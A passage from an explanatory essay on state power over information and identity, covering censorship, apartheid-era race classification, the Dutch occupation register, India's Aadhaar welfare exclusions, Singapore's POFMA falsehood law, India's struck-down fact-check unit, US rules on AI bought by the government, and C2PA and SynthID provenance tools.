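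A regime may not need people to believe it if it can stop them from acting together. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 and 2014 that Chinese censors paid special attention to posts that might bring people out into the streets, whether or not the posts criticised the government. Much harsh criticism stayed online. Other researchers have since argued that much of this surviving criticism was a response to official requests for comments, so critics may have less freedom than the earlier findings implied. Still, the censors' priorities suggest that they worried more about people gathering than about criticism.

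Censors' fear of crowds does not prove that controlling information prevents protest, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the theory. If common knowledge of unrest brings people out, the protests of 1989 should have spread more slowly in parts of East Germany without West German television news. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Holger Kern compared areas with and without that news and concluded that it did not help the protests spread. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later also found no evidence that West German television played an important role, and they warned against broad claims about media and protest elsewhere.

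Some of the first large clashes with the police took place in Dresden, which had the worst television reception, when trains full of refugees from Prague passed through in early October 1989. People in Leipzig did not need television to find one another either. The Nicholas Church had held a prayer for peace every Monday at 5 p.m. for years, so anyone who wanted to join a protest knew where to go and when.

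## What happened when state offices decided what a person was?

A propaganda ministry deals mainly with people who write, broadcast or perform, but a population register covers everyone, and an entry in it can determine where a person lives, works and sends their children to school. Registers are ordinary tools of government, and people missing from them often have trouble collecting a pension or enrolling in school. From 1950 to 1991, South Africa used its register to rank people by race. India built its register largely to deliver benefits to the poor, but some of them lost food because of it.

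### One entry for every South African

South African laws discriminated by race before 1950, but each law defined the races differently. *What's in a name?* (Posel, 2001) describes how a man could be "coloured" when he applied for a job and "native" when he married. "Native" was the official word for black Africans, and "coloured" covered people of mixed ancestry and others who fitted neither of the main groups. Some light-skinned people passed as white, a few of them only during working hours. A 1936 law let educated black people petition to become coloured. The National Party won power in 1948 promising apartheid, the strict separation of races, and wanted to stop people moving between groups.

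The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) gave each person a single classification:

1. Residents filled in forms for the 1951 census.
2. The Director of Census used these to classify each person as white, coloured or native, and sorted the last two groups into subgroups.
3. He entered the result in a national register with an identity number, marital status and, for voters, the polling district.
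4. At sixteen, each person received an identity card that showed the classification or, for black people, the tribe.
5. The Director could pass any entry to any government department that wanted it.

Each district also kept a public list of names and classifications, so people could look up their neighbours.

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless he was generally accepted as coloured. A native was a member of an African "race or tribe", or someone generally accepted as one. Everyone else was coloured. The government knew that these definitions had no scientific basis. The responsible minister told Parliament that the test of race was the judgement of society, and officials thought it a waste of money to look for a more precise test. Posel's *Race as Common Sense* (2001) argues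 that treating race as a social construct added to the classifiers' power, because an official who only had to report what society thought was much harder to refute than one who had to measure something.

### Pencils, earlobes and football

The first classifiers were census workers, many of them unemployed, poorly educated supporters of the governing party. The Director usually accepted their decisions. In 1953 he gave the same power to every official in the Department of Native Affairs, and teams went to workplaces and railway stations. Interviews seem to have taken about twelve minutes in the late 1950s.

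*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how classification systems affect people, collects accounts of the tests officials used to decide a person's race. An official might push a pencil into a man's hair and ask him to bend over. If the pencil stayed in, the official classified him as black. Others felt people's earlobes, because they believed black people had softer ones. Posel describes an official who claimed he could recognise a coloured man by the way he spat, and reports that a board in Johannesburg associated football and low beds with black people, and rugby and high beds with coloured people. One magistrate declared a fair-skinned woman coloured, apparently because she had converted to Islam.

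Officials also asked about jobs, wages, schools and addresses. This made the system circular, because white people had the best jobs and neighbourhoods because of their race, and officials then took a good job or address as evidence that someone was white. A Cape Town board took a man's waiter's uniform as evidence that he was coloured, since coloured men often worked as waiters. Each classifier had his own favourite signs, so relatives could be classified differently. In one case, officials classified one twin as coloured and the other as African.

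### What depended on the entry

Race classification determined how people could vote, where they could live or buy property, which jobs they could apply for, how much pension they received and how good their children's schools were, according to the South African History Archive's *An appalling "science"*. A 1949 law banned marriage between white people and everyone else, and other laws banned sex between them. In the year to June 1967, police charged 671 white men and 602 black and coloured women with breaking the sex laws, and the courts convicted about half of them.

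Black people over sixteen also had to carry a pass book that recorded their jobs and taxes, and could not stay in a white area for more than 72 hours without permission. Police arrested one man in Natal for removing pages from his book. He could not pay the £10 fine, so he went to jail for two months, and afterwards his criminal record kept him out of work. A friend then noticed that the printers had left out pages 33 to 48 and bound in two copies of pages 49 to 64. The man had to take his case to the Supreme Court to clear his name.

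An old clerical note could do as much damage as a new decision. In 1952 two officials called on a skilled machinist at the Cape Town railway workshops because his birth certificate said "mixed". They told him to resign or accept a lower grade, since only Europeans could hold his. He resigned. His wife divorced him, and his sister did not tell him when their mother died. Bowker and Star note that clerks had sometimes written "mixed" only because one parent was, say, Swedish and the other Afrikaans.

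The laws sometimes conflicted. The child of an Indian father and an African mother could grow up in the father's neighbourhood under the housing law, then receive an African identity card at sixteen and have to leave home.

### Boards, courts and Parliament

People could object to their classification before a board of at least three members, chaired by a judge or magistrate. They could bring a lawyer, question witnesses and then appeal to the Supreme Court. But the average wait was fourteen months, and how they lived in the meantime could be used as evidence against them. If a child who claimed to be white enrolled in a coloured school, that counted against her claim. One Cape Town girl studied by post for eight years for this reason. Her family's appeal succeeded, but they could afford it only because a stranger who had read about them lent them 500 rand.

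Successfully challenging a racial classification could also be dangerous. In 1967 the government reclassified the boxer Ronnie van der Walt as coloured and told the boxing authorities, who took him off the bill on the day of a fight. He could have tried to prove that he was white, but an investigation would probably have revealed his wife's coloured ancestry, and the state could then have prosecuted him for living with her. The family moved to Britain.

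Anyone could challenge somebody else's classification by paying a deposit, which the state refunded if the challenge succeeded. This gave people a cheap way to attack an enemy. Bowker and Star reproduce the figures for 1968, when the official word for black Africans had become "Bantu":

| Change | People reclassified | At their own request |
|---|---|---|
| Bantu to coloured | 136 | 136 |
| Coloured to white | 91 | 91 |
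| White to coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 |

Everyone who moved to a more privileged group had asked to. Of the 38 who moved down, 34 had not.

Accounts give different impressions of how many people challenged their classification. Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 applied to change it and that few succeeded, whereas Posel calls appeals remarkably rare. Both may be right, because applying to an official was different from appealing to a board, and 100,000 people were less than 1% of the population. Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, shows 353 appeals waiting for a hearing that March. Posel adds that people who did not appeal may have agreed with the official's decision or been unable to challenge it.

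The courts were a real check for the few people who reached them. In *Negotiating racial boundaries*, Erasmus examined 38 Supreme Court cases from 1956 to 1974 over which group someone belonged to, and individuals won 28 of them. These cases set precedents, so they may not be typical. The judges often found that officials had broken their own procedures. The board had classified a Mr De Bruin as Bantu, but in 1973 a court reclassified him as coloured, partly because nobody had explained to him that he ought to give evidence.

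Individuals won 21 of the 24 cases before 1970 but only 7 of the 14 after that. The government had responded to defeats by changing the law. Parliament amended the Act at least ten times, often retroactively, so a person could lose under a rule that had not existed when the case began. The white neighbours of David Wong, a Chinese man in Durban, swore that they accepted him as white, and officials had to give him a white identity card. Parliament responded in 1962 with an amendment that tied people to the descent they claimed.

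In 1951 South Africa's Parliament removed coloured voters in the Cape from the main electoral roll. The highest court struck the law down because the constitution required a two-thirds majority. Parliament then declared itself a court with power to overrule the judges, who rejected that too. So the government packed the Senate to get a two-thirds majority and took the voters off the roll in 1956. The judges could overturn officials' decisions, but a determined majority in Parliament could change the law they had to apply.

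Even a favourable ruling might not restore a person's old life. Sandra Laing had darker skin than her two white parents, and her school expelled her at ten. Officials reclassified her as coloured, which meant she could legally live at home only as a servant. Her parents got the decision reversed, but white families still did not want her in their schools. She later lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so the relationship would be legal.

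Parliament repealed the Act in 1991. The state stopped classifying newborn babies but kept the existing entries until the 1994 constitution, because the previous constitution still allocated votes by race. South African employment law still uses the racial categories, now to give preference to people whom apartheid held back.

### The Dutch register under German occupation

South Africa's government built its register to discriminate, but Dutch officials built theirs in the 1930s for ordinary administration. Each resident had a card that was forwarded when they moved to another town. The officials were proud of the register, and two of them, Methorst and Lentz, described it in a German statistics journal in 1936, four years before Germany invaded the Netherlands.

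In February 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register with their town halls. Clerks added the information to the existing cards and attached a tab marked J, or B for people of partly Jewish descent, to make the cards quick to find. The Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* reports that 160,820 people had registered by August, and that almost everyone obeyed because they did not know what was coming. Jacob Lentz, who had helped set up the register, also designed a compulsory identity card with a photograph and fingerprint. Officials later stamped a J on the cards of Jews. The SS used these records to draw up deportation lists, according to Kenyon College, which holds one of Lentz's letters.

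The Germans and their helpers killed up to 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France, according to *General Introduction Part II*, a training course from EHRI, a network of Holocaust archives. Many historians have treated the registration of Jews as an essential reason for the difference. Tammes tested this in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* by comparing 21 countries and areas, and then all Dutch municipalities, and found that registration by itself had no significant effect on the share of Jews killed. With only 21 places, the first comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Historians also point to the unusual strength of the SS and the Nazi party in the German administration of the Netherlands.

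Members of the Dutch resistance thought the records mattered. In March 1943 they set fire to Amsterdam's registry and destroyed about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of the people involved. The register helped the Germans find people, but nobody has shown that it explains the Dutch death toll. Historians have firmly established that it changed purpose quickly. In 1941 the clerks only had to add one fact to the existing system.

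### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Many people suffer because they are not on any official register. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A labourer without papers may be unable to open a bank account, and a corrupt official can collect wages in the name of a worker who does not exist. India's answer is Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government has issued more than 1.3 billion of these numbers. The law forbids the authority that runs Aadhaar to collect information about race, religion or caste. Aadhaar is meant to establish that each holder is one real person and not somebody else, which is close to what online proof-of-human systems try to do.

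The best evidence for the benefits comes from a related project in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied fingerprint-linked smartcards used to pay pensions, and wages from a public jobs programme. The government introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so the economists could compare subdistricts that had the cards with those still waiting. Workers got their wages faster and more predictably, and officials stole less. The time workers saved was by itself worth as much as the system cost. People did not lose access to the programmes, partly because officials could still pay those who had no card.

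### Fingerprints for rice in Jharkhand

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), by the same three economists, reports a worse result from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that began to require Aadhaar for subsidised food. Dealers in village shops had been keeping some of the grain and recording it as sold. To stop this, the state made a member of each household give a fingerprint before collecting its ration.

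The experiment covered 132 subdistricts with about 15 million recipients. The state introduced fingerprint checks in 87 randomly chosen subdistricts in 2016 and left the other 45 until later. The economists then surveyed a sample of 3,840 households about what they had received and compared their answers with what the government had sent.

The checks alone did not reduce theft. A dealer could take a customer's fingerprint for the full ration and still hand over less. Most households received about as much as before, with slightly more trouble. But about a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%.

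In July 2017 the state started using the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and cut his deliveries by that amount. Total deliveries fell sharply. The economists estimated that most of the fall was grain that dealers had been stealing, which saved the public a good deal of money, but that roughly a fifth to a third was food that genuine recipients had been getting. Dealers who had already sold their hidden stock could not replace it, and some of their customers went without. Because the state made this change everywhere at about the same time, the estimate comes from comparing trends before and after, which is weaker evidence than the random comparison.

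The economists estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, saying their holders were "ghosts" who did not exist. The economists checked a sample and found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl named Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, and the state blamed malaria.

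Jharkhand also claimed to have removed nearly 300,000 names from its pension lists, but it would not publish the names, so outsiders could not easily check its account. The Wire's *In Jharkhand's Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* describes how researchers obtained the list for one town and looked for the people on it. They found that the state had cut off some of its neediest pensioners.

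The two states had similar technology, but officials used it differently. Andhra Pradesh let people without a working card collect their money, while Jharkhand used the records to cut supplies and cancel cards. Muralidharan and colleagues later drew five lessons from more than ten years of research, and the first was to build in safeguards.

### One mistake, several losses

An error in a register does more harm when more services rely on it. Suppose everyone needs five services, and each service checks identity separately and wrongly refuses 1 person in 100. If the mistakes are independent, about 4.9% of people lose at least one service (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049), but almost nobody loses all five. If all five services instead rely on one register with the same error rate, only 1% of people are refused, but they lose all five services.

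Both arrangements produce 5,000 wrongful refusals for every 100,000 people, so an official who counts only refusals will see no difference. A person who loses only her bank account can usually still get her food ration and borrow money from a colleague, but if she loses her wages, bank account and ration on the same day, she may be unable to pay the bus fare to the office that could restore them. The shared register does have one advantage if someone corrects the error quickly, since fixing a single entry restores all five services.

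### What the Supreme Court allowed

In September 2018, India's Supreme Court limited which services could require an Aadhaar identity number. Four of the five judges let the government require it for welfare benefits and tax records. They stopped the government from requiring it for bank accounts and mobile phones, said schools could not demand it for admission, and struck down a rule that let private companies insist on it by contract. They also objected that only the authority running Aadhaar could start a prosecution under the Aadhaar law, and said individuals should be able to complain too.

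The majority of India's Supreme Court accepted the government's figure that Aadhaar identity checks succeeded 99.76% of the time, and said it would be wrong to scrap a system that worked for nearly everyone. Among a billion people, the remaining 0.24% is 2.4 million. The court said that people whose fingerprints failed should be able to prove their identity another way, but a villager whose ration dealer turns her away has to know this and persuade him to accept other proof. Justice Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole law.

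Some of the limits have since loosened. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed, and rules issued in January 2025 let private firms apply to use it for a wider range of services. In September 2025 the Supreme Court told election officials revising the voter list in the state of Bihar to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. A customer can still legally show a bank another document instead, but someone who depends on subsidised food generally has to provide the Aadhaar number.

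## Which governments can now declare a statement false?

Population registers let officials rule on who people are, and over the past ten years some governments have also taken the power to rule on whether online posts are true. In 2016 China made it a crime to spread rumours that undermine economic or social order, and in 2018 it told microblogging sites to point out and rebut rumours, according to Goh (2024), in *Five years of Pofma*, an analysis for Singapore's Straits Times newspaper. Singapore's law is the most useful to study because ministers use it openly, publish a running count of their orders and sometimes have to defend them in court. India tried to set up a similar system, but its judges stopped it. The United States has no such law, but its government has begun to define truthfulness for the AI systems it buys.

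### How a minister declares a statement false

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, which Singaporeans call POFMA, came into force in October 2019. The text published in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) sets out this procedure:

1. Any minister may act if someone has made a false statement of fact available online to at least one person in Singapore.
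2. The minister must also believe that acting is in the public interest. This covers security, public health and elections, but also preventing a fall in public confidence in the government.
3. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which must obey, to issue a direction.
4. The recipient carries out the direction by the deadline and pays the cost.

During an election campaign, senior civil servants take over this power from the ministers.

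The law defines a statement of fact as anything a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. It treats a statement as false if it is false or misleading, in whole or in part, alone or in context, so a sentence can be accurate word for word and still be legally false. When the government introduced the law, it promised that opinion, criticism, satire and parody would fall outside it, but a minister first decides whether a post belongs to one of those categories.

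Ministers mostly use the correction direction, which requires an author to add a notice that the post is false, with a link to the government's account. The post stays up, and the direction can apply even if the author did not know the statement was false. Anyone who ignores it without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also order the platform to show the notice or internet providers to block a website. After three falsehoods in six months, a minister can declare a site or page a "declared online location". Its owner must then warn readers and may not earn money from it, much as Meduza lost its advertisers when Russia labelled it a foreign agent.

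Knowingly spreading a harmful falsehood is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender used a bot or fake account to spread it faster. In March 2026, prosecutors brought what seems to have been the first such charge, against Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a government critic who posted videos on TikTok.

The Act also lets ministers order a platform to shut out accounts that bots control or that people run under a false identity, if people use them to spread a falsehood or mislead the public in a coordinated way. As of July 2026, no minister had used this power.

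### What a court can reverse

A recipient who disagrees must first ask the same minister to cancel the direction. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, which may set the direction aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. The court decides for itself whether the statement is false but leaves the judgement about the public interest to the minister. The direction normally stays in force until the appeal succeeds.

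The opposition Singapore Democratic Party (SDP) was one of the first to challenge a correction direction. In a June 2019 article it referred to a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals and managers losing their jobs. On 14 December the manpower minister gave the party until 4 p.m. the next day to add correction notices to the article and to two Facebook posts that linked to it. The party complied. It asked the minister to cancel the directions on 3 January, was refused on the 6th and went to court on the 8th. The High Court dismissed its case on 5 February 2020, but the Court of Appeal did not rule until October 2021. Singapore held a general election between the two rulings, while the directions were still in force.

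The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021) combined the SDP's case with that of The Online Citizen, an independent news site. Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. In the SDP's case, Justice Ang Cheng Hock put it on the minister. He reasoned that free speech was the starting point, so anyone restricting it had to justify doing so, and that ministers have far more information and money than the people they correct. In the other case, Justice Belinda Ang put the burden on the statement's author.

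The Court of Appeal agreed with Justice Belinda Ang. As Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains, the recipient must first show reasonable grounds for suspecting that the direction is wrong. The minister must then answer with evidence, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. The judges reasoned mainly that courts presume officials act lawfully until there is cause for doubt, and that without this first requirement anyone could force a minister into court with a baseless challenge.

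How hard that hurdle is to clear depends on who holds the evidence. The Online Citizen reported a Malaysian group's claim, which came from an unnamed former prison officer, that guards in Singapore kicked prisoners' necks to break them if the rope snapped during a hanging. The site attributed the claim to the group and said it had asked the ministry for comment. The court held that repeating an allegation neutrally still communicates it, and that the site had offered no evidence that the allegation was true. The court may well have been right about the prison, but a reporter has no way to inspect an execution chamber and can hardly call an anonymous officer as a witness without exposing him.

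The judges also ruled that if a post has several reasonable meanings, a direction can stand as long as one of them is false and an appreciable part of the audience would read it that way. They therefore upheld the manpower minister's reading of "rising proportion" as a claim that the number of people losing their jobs was rising. But a proportion can rise while the number falls, as when a firm dismisses 10 of its 100 managers one year (10%) and 9 of its remaining 60 the next (15%). The difference may not have mattered in this case, since Justice Ang Cheng Hock had read the sentence as a claim about proportions and still ruled against the party. Under the general rule, though, an author can have to label a true statement false because some readers will misunderstand it.

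The SDP won on one point. A graph in its second Facebook post showed "local" employment falling, and the minister had taken "local" to include foreigners with permanent residence. The court found that readers would have understood it to mean citizens, and set aside the half of one direction that dealt with the graph.

The court held that a statement keeps its constitutional protection as free speech until a court, not a minister, finds it false. It also held that a correction direction does not restrict free speech, because the author can leave the post up and tell readers that she disputes the notice. In Singapore, the courts therefore have the final say in law on whether a statement is false, but ministers decide first, and their version stays beside the author's during any appeal.

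### Who has received directions

By 1 July 2026, ministers had used the Act in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They had issued 146 correction directions to authors, 39 to platforms, and 5 requiring platforms or the media to carry a correction to the general public. They had also issued 5 orders to block websites, but had never used their power to order an author to take a statement down.

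Goh examined the 163 orders of all kinds issued up to June 2024. Of these, 44 concerned Covid-19 and 11 concerned a controversy over state-owned bungalows that two ministers had rented. Officials issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 election campaign. Alex Tan, who ran several anti-government Facebook pages, received the most orders, with 27. The Online Citizen and its successor site received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the small opposition Reform Party, received 12. These three received more than a third of the orders.

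That concentration does not prove bias, because the three may have published more falsehoods than other people. Carol Soon, a researcher who testified to Parliament's committee before the law passed, told Goh that falsehoods exist in many corners of the internet but that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists, which she took as a sign that it recognised their influence. Testing whether ministers apply the law evenly would require a list of false statements by the government's supporters that no minister corrected. The official count includes only the cases that ministers chose.

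### The government's case and its critics'

Singapore's government argues that falsehoods spread faster online than corrections do, stay there indefinitely, and reach people offline who never saw the original post. A correction direction lets the government respond quickly. When a rumour spread that Covid-19 had closed a railway station, the authorities refuted it within about a day. The law professor Eugene Tan told Goh that the direction gives the government something like a right of reply. The post usually stays up, so readers can compare the claim with the government's notice and often the author's protest. This makes the power much milder than the licensing Milton opposed, which left readers with nothing to judge.

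The government is not always quick, however. Goh found that the most common gap between a post and an order was one day, but the average was 6.25 days. Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist, saw some tension between that average and the promise of speed. If the government can wait a week, it is less obvious why a judge could not review the evidence first. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* reports that the opposition Workers' Party has asked for this, arguing that courts should be the primary arbiters of falsehood.

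CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026), published by an international alliance of campaign groups, claims that the government has overwhelmingly used the Act against its critics and human rights activists. It cites Kokila Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty. In April 2026 prosecutors charged her with ignoring a direction about posts which claimed, among other things, that the state schedules and postpones executions arbitrarily and without regard for due process. The government treats this as a false statement of fact, while her supporters call it an opinion. The word "arbitrarily" could reasonably be read as either fact or opinion.

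In September 2025 the government ordered the comedian Sammy Obeid to correct posts about his application for a performance licence. He had written that the state media regulator, IMDA, made him cut every reference to Gaza and then rejected his script. When he did not comply, the digital minister ordered Meta and X to show the correction notice, according to MDDI's *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office* (2025). IMDA's account of its dealings with Obeid may be true, but IMDA answers to that minister, and the first ruling on a complaint about it came through the POFMA Office, which is part of IMDA.

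In March 2026 ministers for the first time required a correction in a printed newspaper. The Online Citizen had to pay S$10,400 for a quarter of a page in The Straits Times, over an article about the reappointment of the attorney-general. Ministers pointed to the site's record of 24 correction directions in six years, according to CNA's *TOC's 'persistent falsehoods' prompt first use of POFMA clause* (2026). The site had challenged three of them in court and lost each time. It said it complied because the law required it to, not because it agreed.

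Some effects of the law do not appear in any count. Alton Chua, who studies misinformation, credited the government with using the Act in a calibrated way, but told Goh he could not tell whether ministers had spared academics or academics had censored themselves. Eugene Tan noted that some people may assume a statement is probably true if no minister has corrected it. The experiments on warning labels found the same tendency. If people do assume this, a government that corrects 92 cases in seven years would unintentionally make the statements it leaves uncorrected seem more credible.

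### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's central government amended its internet rules so that it could appoint a unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" online content about its own business. The unit could not delete anything itself. India, like many countries, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a platform that kept hosting flagged content risked losing that protection, and few companies would take that risk for one user's post.

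The comedian Kunal Kamra, who makes fun of politicians, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, as did the Editors Guild of India and others. While the case ran, the government's lawyers promised that it would not launch the unit, and extended the promise eleven times, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024). On 31 January 2024 the two judges disagreed. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down, but Justice Neela Gokhale would have kept it because she thought the government was best placed to know the facts about its own work, and that officials were not biased merely because the government had appointed them.

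In March the government named the fact-checkers in its press office as the official unit, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day. On 20 September a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie between Justices Patel and Gokhale in Patel's favour. Six days later, Gokhale and another judge formally struck the rule down in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024).

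The majority had several grounds:

- India's constitution lists the reasons for which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood is not among them.
- The rule gave the central government a protection against false claims that nobody else had, and made it the judge of claims about itself.
- It restricted people's right to practise their profession, since a journalist could print an article freely but risked losing the same article online.
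- "Fake, false or misleading" was too vague.
- The government had gone beyond the powers that Parliament gave it in the Information Technology Act.

The last ground is the easiest to overcome, because Parliament could pass a new law. The first would be harder, though the Supreme Court could disagree with it. The press office's fact-checkers continue to publish verdicts, which platforms and readers may ignore. The government can still block online material for reasons such as national security and public order, but not simply because it is false.

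### Truth in American government contracts

American courts have been hostile to general laws against lying, though people can still face penalties for particular kinds of lies, such as fraud, libel and perjury. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having earned a military medal. Four justices wrote that the country's constitutional tradition "stands against the idea that we need Oceania's Ministry of Truth", a reference to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

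In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on matters such as Russian propaganda and the lies that smugglers tell migrants. The board had no power to label, remove or punish anything, so anyone who disagreed with it could have ignored it, and it was never the threat its name suggested. But the department explained this badly and late. Republican politicians called the board a ministry of truth, and many Americans thought the government was building one. The department paused the board after three weeks, its director resigned, and in August the department abolished it. The board collapsed because of its name and the public's suspicion, without any court ruling on it.

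The government's later policy on AI has more force because it is tied to federal contracts. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order against federal censorship, in which he accused the previous administration of suppressing speech in the name of fighting misinformation. In July he signed another, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. First, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, respect historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. Second, it must be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

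These principles can conflict. The ideas that the order associates with such dogma include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race. Researchers have sent employers thousands of matched, invented job applications, and many of these experiments found that applicants with names common among black Americans got fewer replies. A model that reports this accurately satisfies the first principle, but a hostile reader could say it breaks the second. Somebody in the government has to decide whether it does, and the developer might lose a contract over an accurate answer.

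The White House budget office softened this in its guidance of December 2025. Agencies mostly judge a developer by its documents, such as its usage policy, model description and system for receiving complaints, so they don't have to rule on each answer. The order also lets developers comply by disclosing the instructions they give a model, and gives them time to fix a problem before an agency cancels a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed adding the neutrality rule to its standard contract terms.

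The order applies only to what the government buys, and every customer may choose its supplier. A company can sell one model to the government and another to the public. But if training two models costs too much, it may sell the same one to both, and a rule for federal offices would then affect the answers everybody gets.

A further order, also from December 2025, applies beyond contracts. It directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models change their "truthful outputs". The main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. An order cannot cancel a state law, so judges would have to settle any dispute. But the argument that federal law overrides such a law works only if someone first decides which output was truthful, and the order sets no method for doing so.

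### Three systems compared

| | Singapore's POFMA | India's fact-check unit | US rules for AI the government buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Any minister, including on claims about the government | A unit appointed by the central government, on claims about that government | The agency buying the model, under White House guidance |
| **Who must prove what** | The author must raise a reasonable suspicion that the direction is wrong, and the minister must then answer it | The unit did not have to prove anything to the author before flagging a post | The developer must document how its model follows the principles |
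| **Can an independent court reverse it?** | Yes, on three grounds, while the direction usually stays in force | Yes, and a court struck down the whole rule | A developer can dispute a cancelled contract, but users have no clear way to challenge a model's answers |

Singapore and India both let judges review the government's decisions, but the Indian unit could not start work until the judges had finished, so Kamra never had a post flagged under the rule. In Singapore, the SDP had to publish the government's version within about a day, and spent almost two years trying to remove it.

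Judges in Singapore also work under a parliament that one party controls. The People's Action Party has governed since before independence in 1965 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025, according to CIVICUS Monitor. That is well over the two-thirds it needs to amend the constitution. If the courts began to overturn many directions, the government could change the law, as South Africa's government did when people kept winning their classification cases. Singapore's government has not needed to, because the courts have upheld nearly everything that mattered to it.

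## Who decides whether something is machine-made or fictional?

Singapore's government promised that its falsehoods law would not apply to satire or parody, but somebody still has to decide which posts are satire. Now that AI systems can produce convincing pictures, voices and articles, somebody also has to decide which works are machine-made. Technology companies do most of the checking for machine-made works, using signed records, watermarks and detectors that estimate a work's origin from its content. These tools cannot identify fiction, so publishers, regulators and courts have to do that.

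### How a camera signs a photograph

The main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which has more than 300 members. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, its technical specification, describes how a camera would use it:

1. The camera writes a record of what it did, with details about itself.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds this to the record.
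3. It signs the record with a secret key and stores it in the file with a certificate. The certificate comes from a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys.
4. A checking program later recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certification authority on a list of trusted ones.

Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed records, so a file can carry its history. Anyone can repeat the calculations that check these records, but people decide who goes on the trust list. If the signer's certification authority isn't on any list a program uses, the program reports the signer as untrusted, even if nobody has altered the file.

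C2PA keeps its own list instead of borrowing one from web browsers because it wants only trusted organisations to issue these records (C2PA, 2025). An 11-member steering committee governs C2PA. Companies that make cameras or editing software must sign a legal agreement and supply evidence about their product's design, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. When the programme opened in June 2025, companies vouched for their own compliance because C2PA could not yet audit them, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme.

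The committee has a lot of influence over whose records pass, but not the final say. Checking programs must include C2PA's list and may add others. Paquin's *Trust List Information* mentions one for news publishers. Users can also keep an "address book" of signers they trust, such as an unlisted local newspaper, though most people will probably keep whatever list their program came with.

Withdrawing trust can also hurt honest people. A flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera, which became known in September 2025, let people forge its signatures. According to imgkey, an unsigned website about image provenance, the affected certificates were no longer trusted until Nikon fixed the software. That was a reasonable response to forgery, but honest photographers lost their proof too.

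A signed record is also easy to lose. Social media sites often remove it when they resize a picture, and anyone can delete it, so a missing record is little evidence of where a picture came from.

### Who holds the key to a watermark?

A watermark lasts longer because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of a picture or the waveform of a recording. Google has put it in more than 180 billion images and videos, according to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026). OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao also use it, and Apple plans to.

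Until October 2026, only a limited group of testers could use Google's dedicated checking site. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* asked applicants to be working journalists or professional fact-checkers and to give a company email address. Anyone can now use the site, but Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* reports that visitors must log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account.

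A sample result from Google's SynthID detector reads "made or edited with Google AI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. If Marta, the nurse in the invented case, had brightened her photo with one of Google's AI tools, it could get the same label as an AI-generated picture of a hospital that does not exist. A negative result is weak evidence that an image was made without AI, since many companies don't use SynthID.

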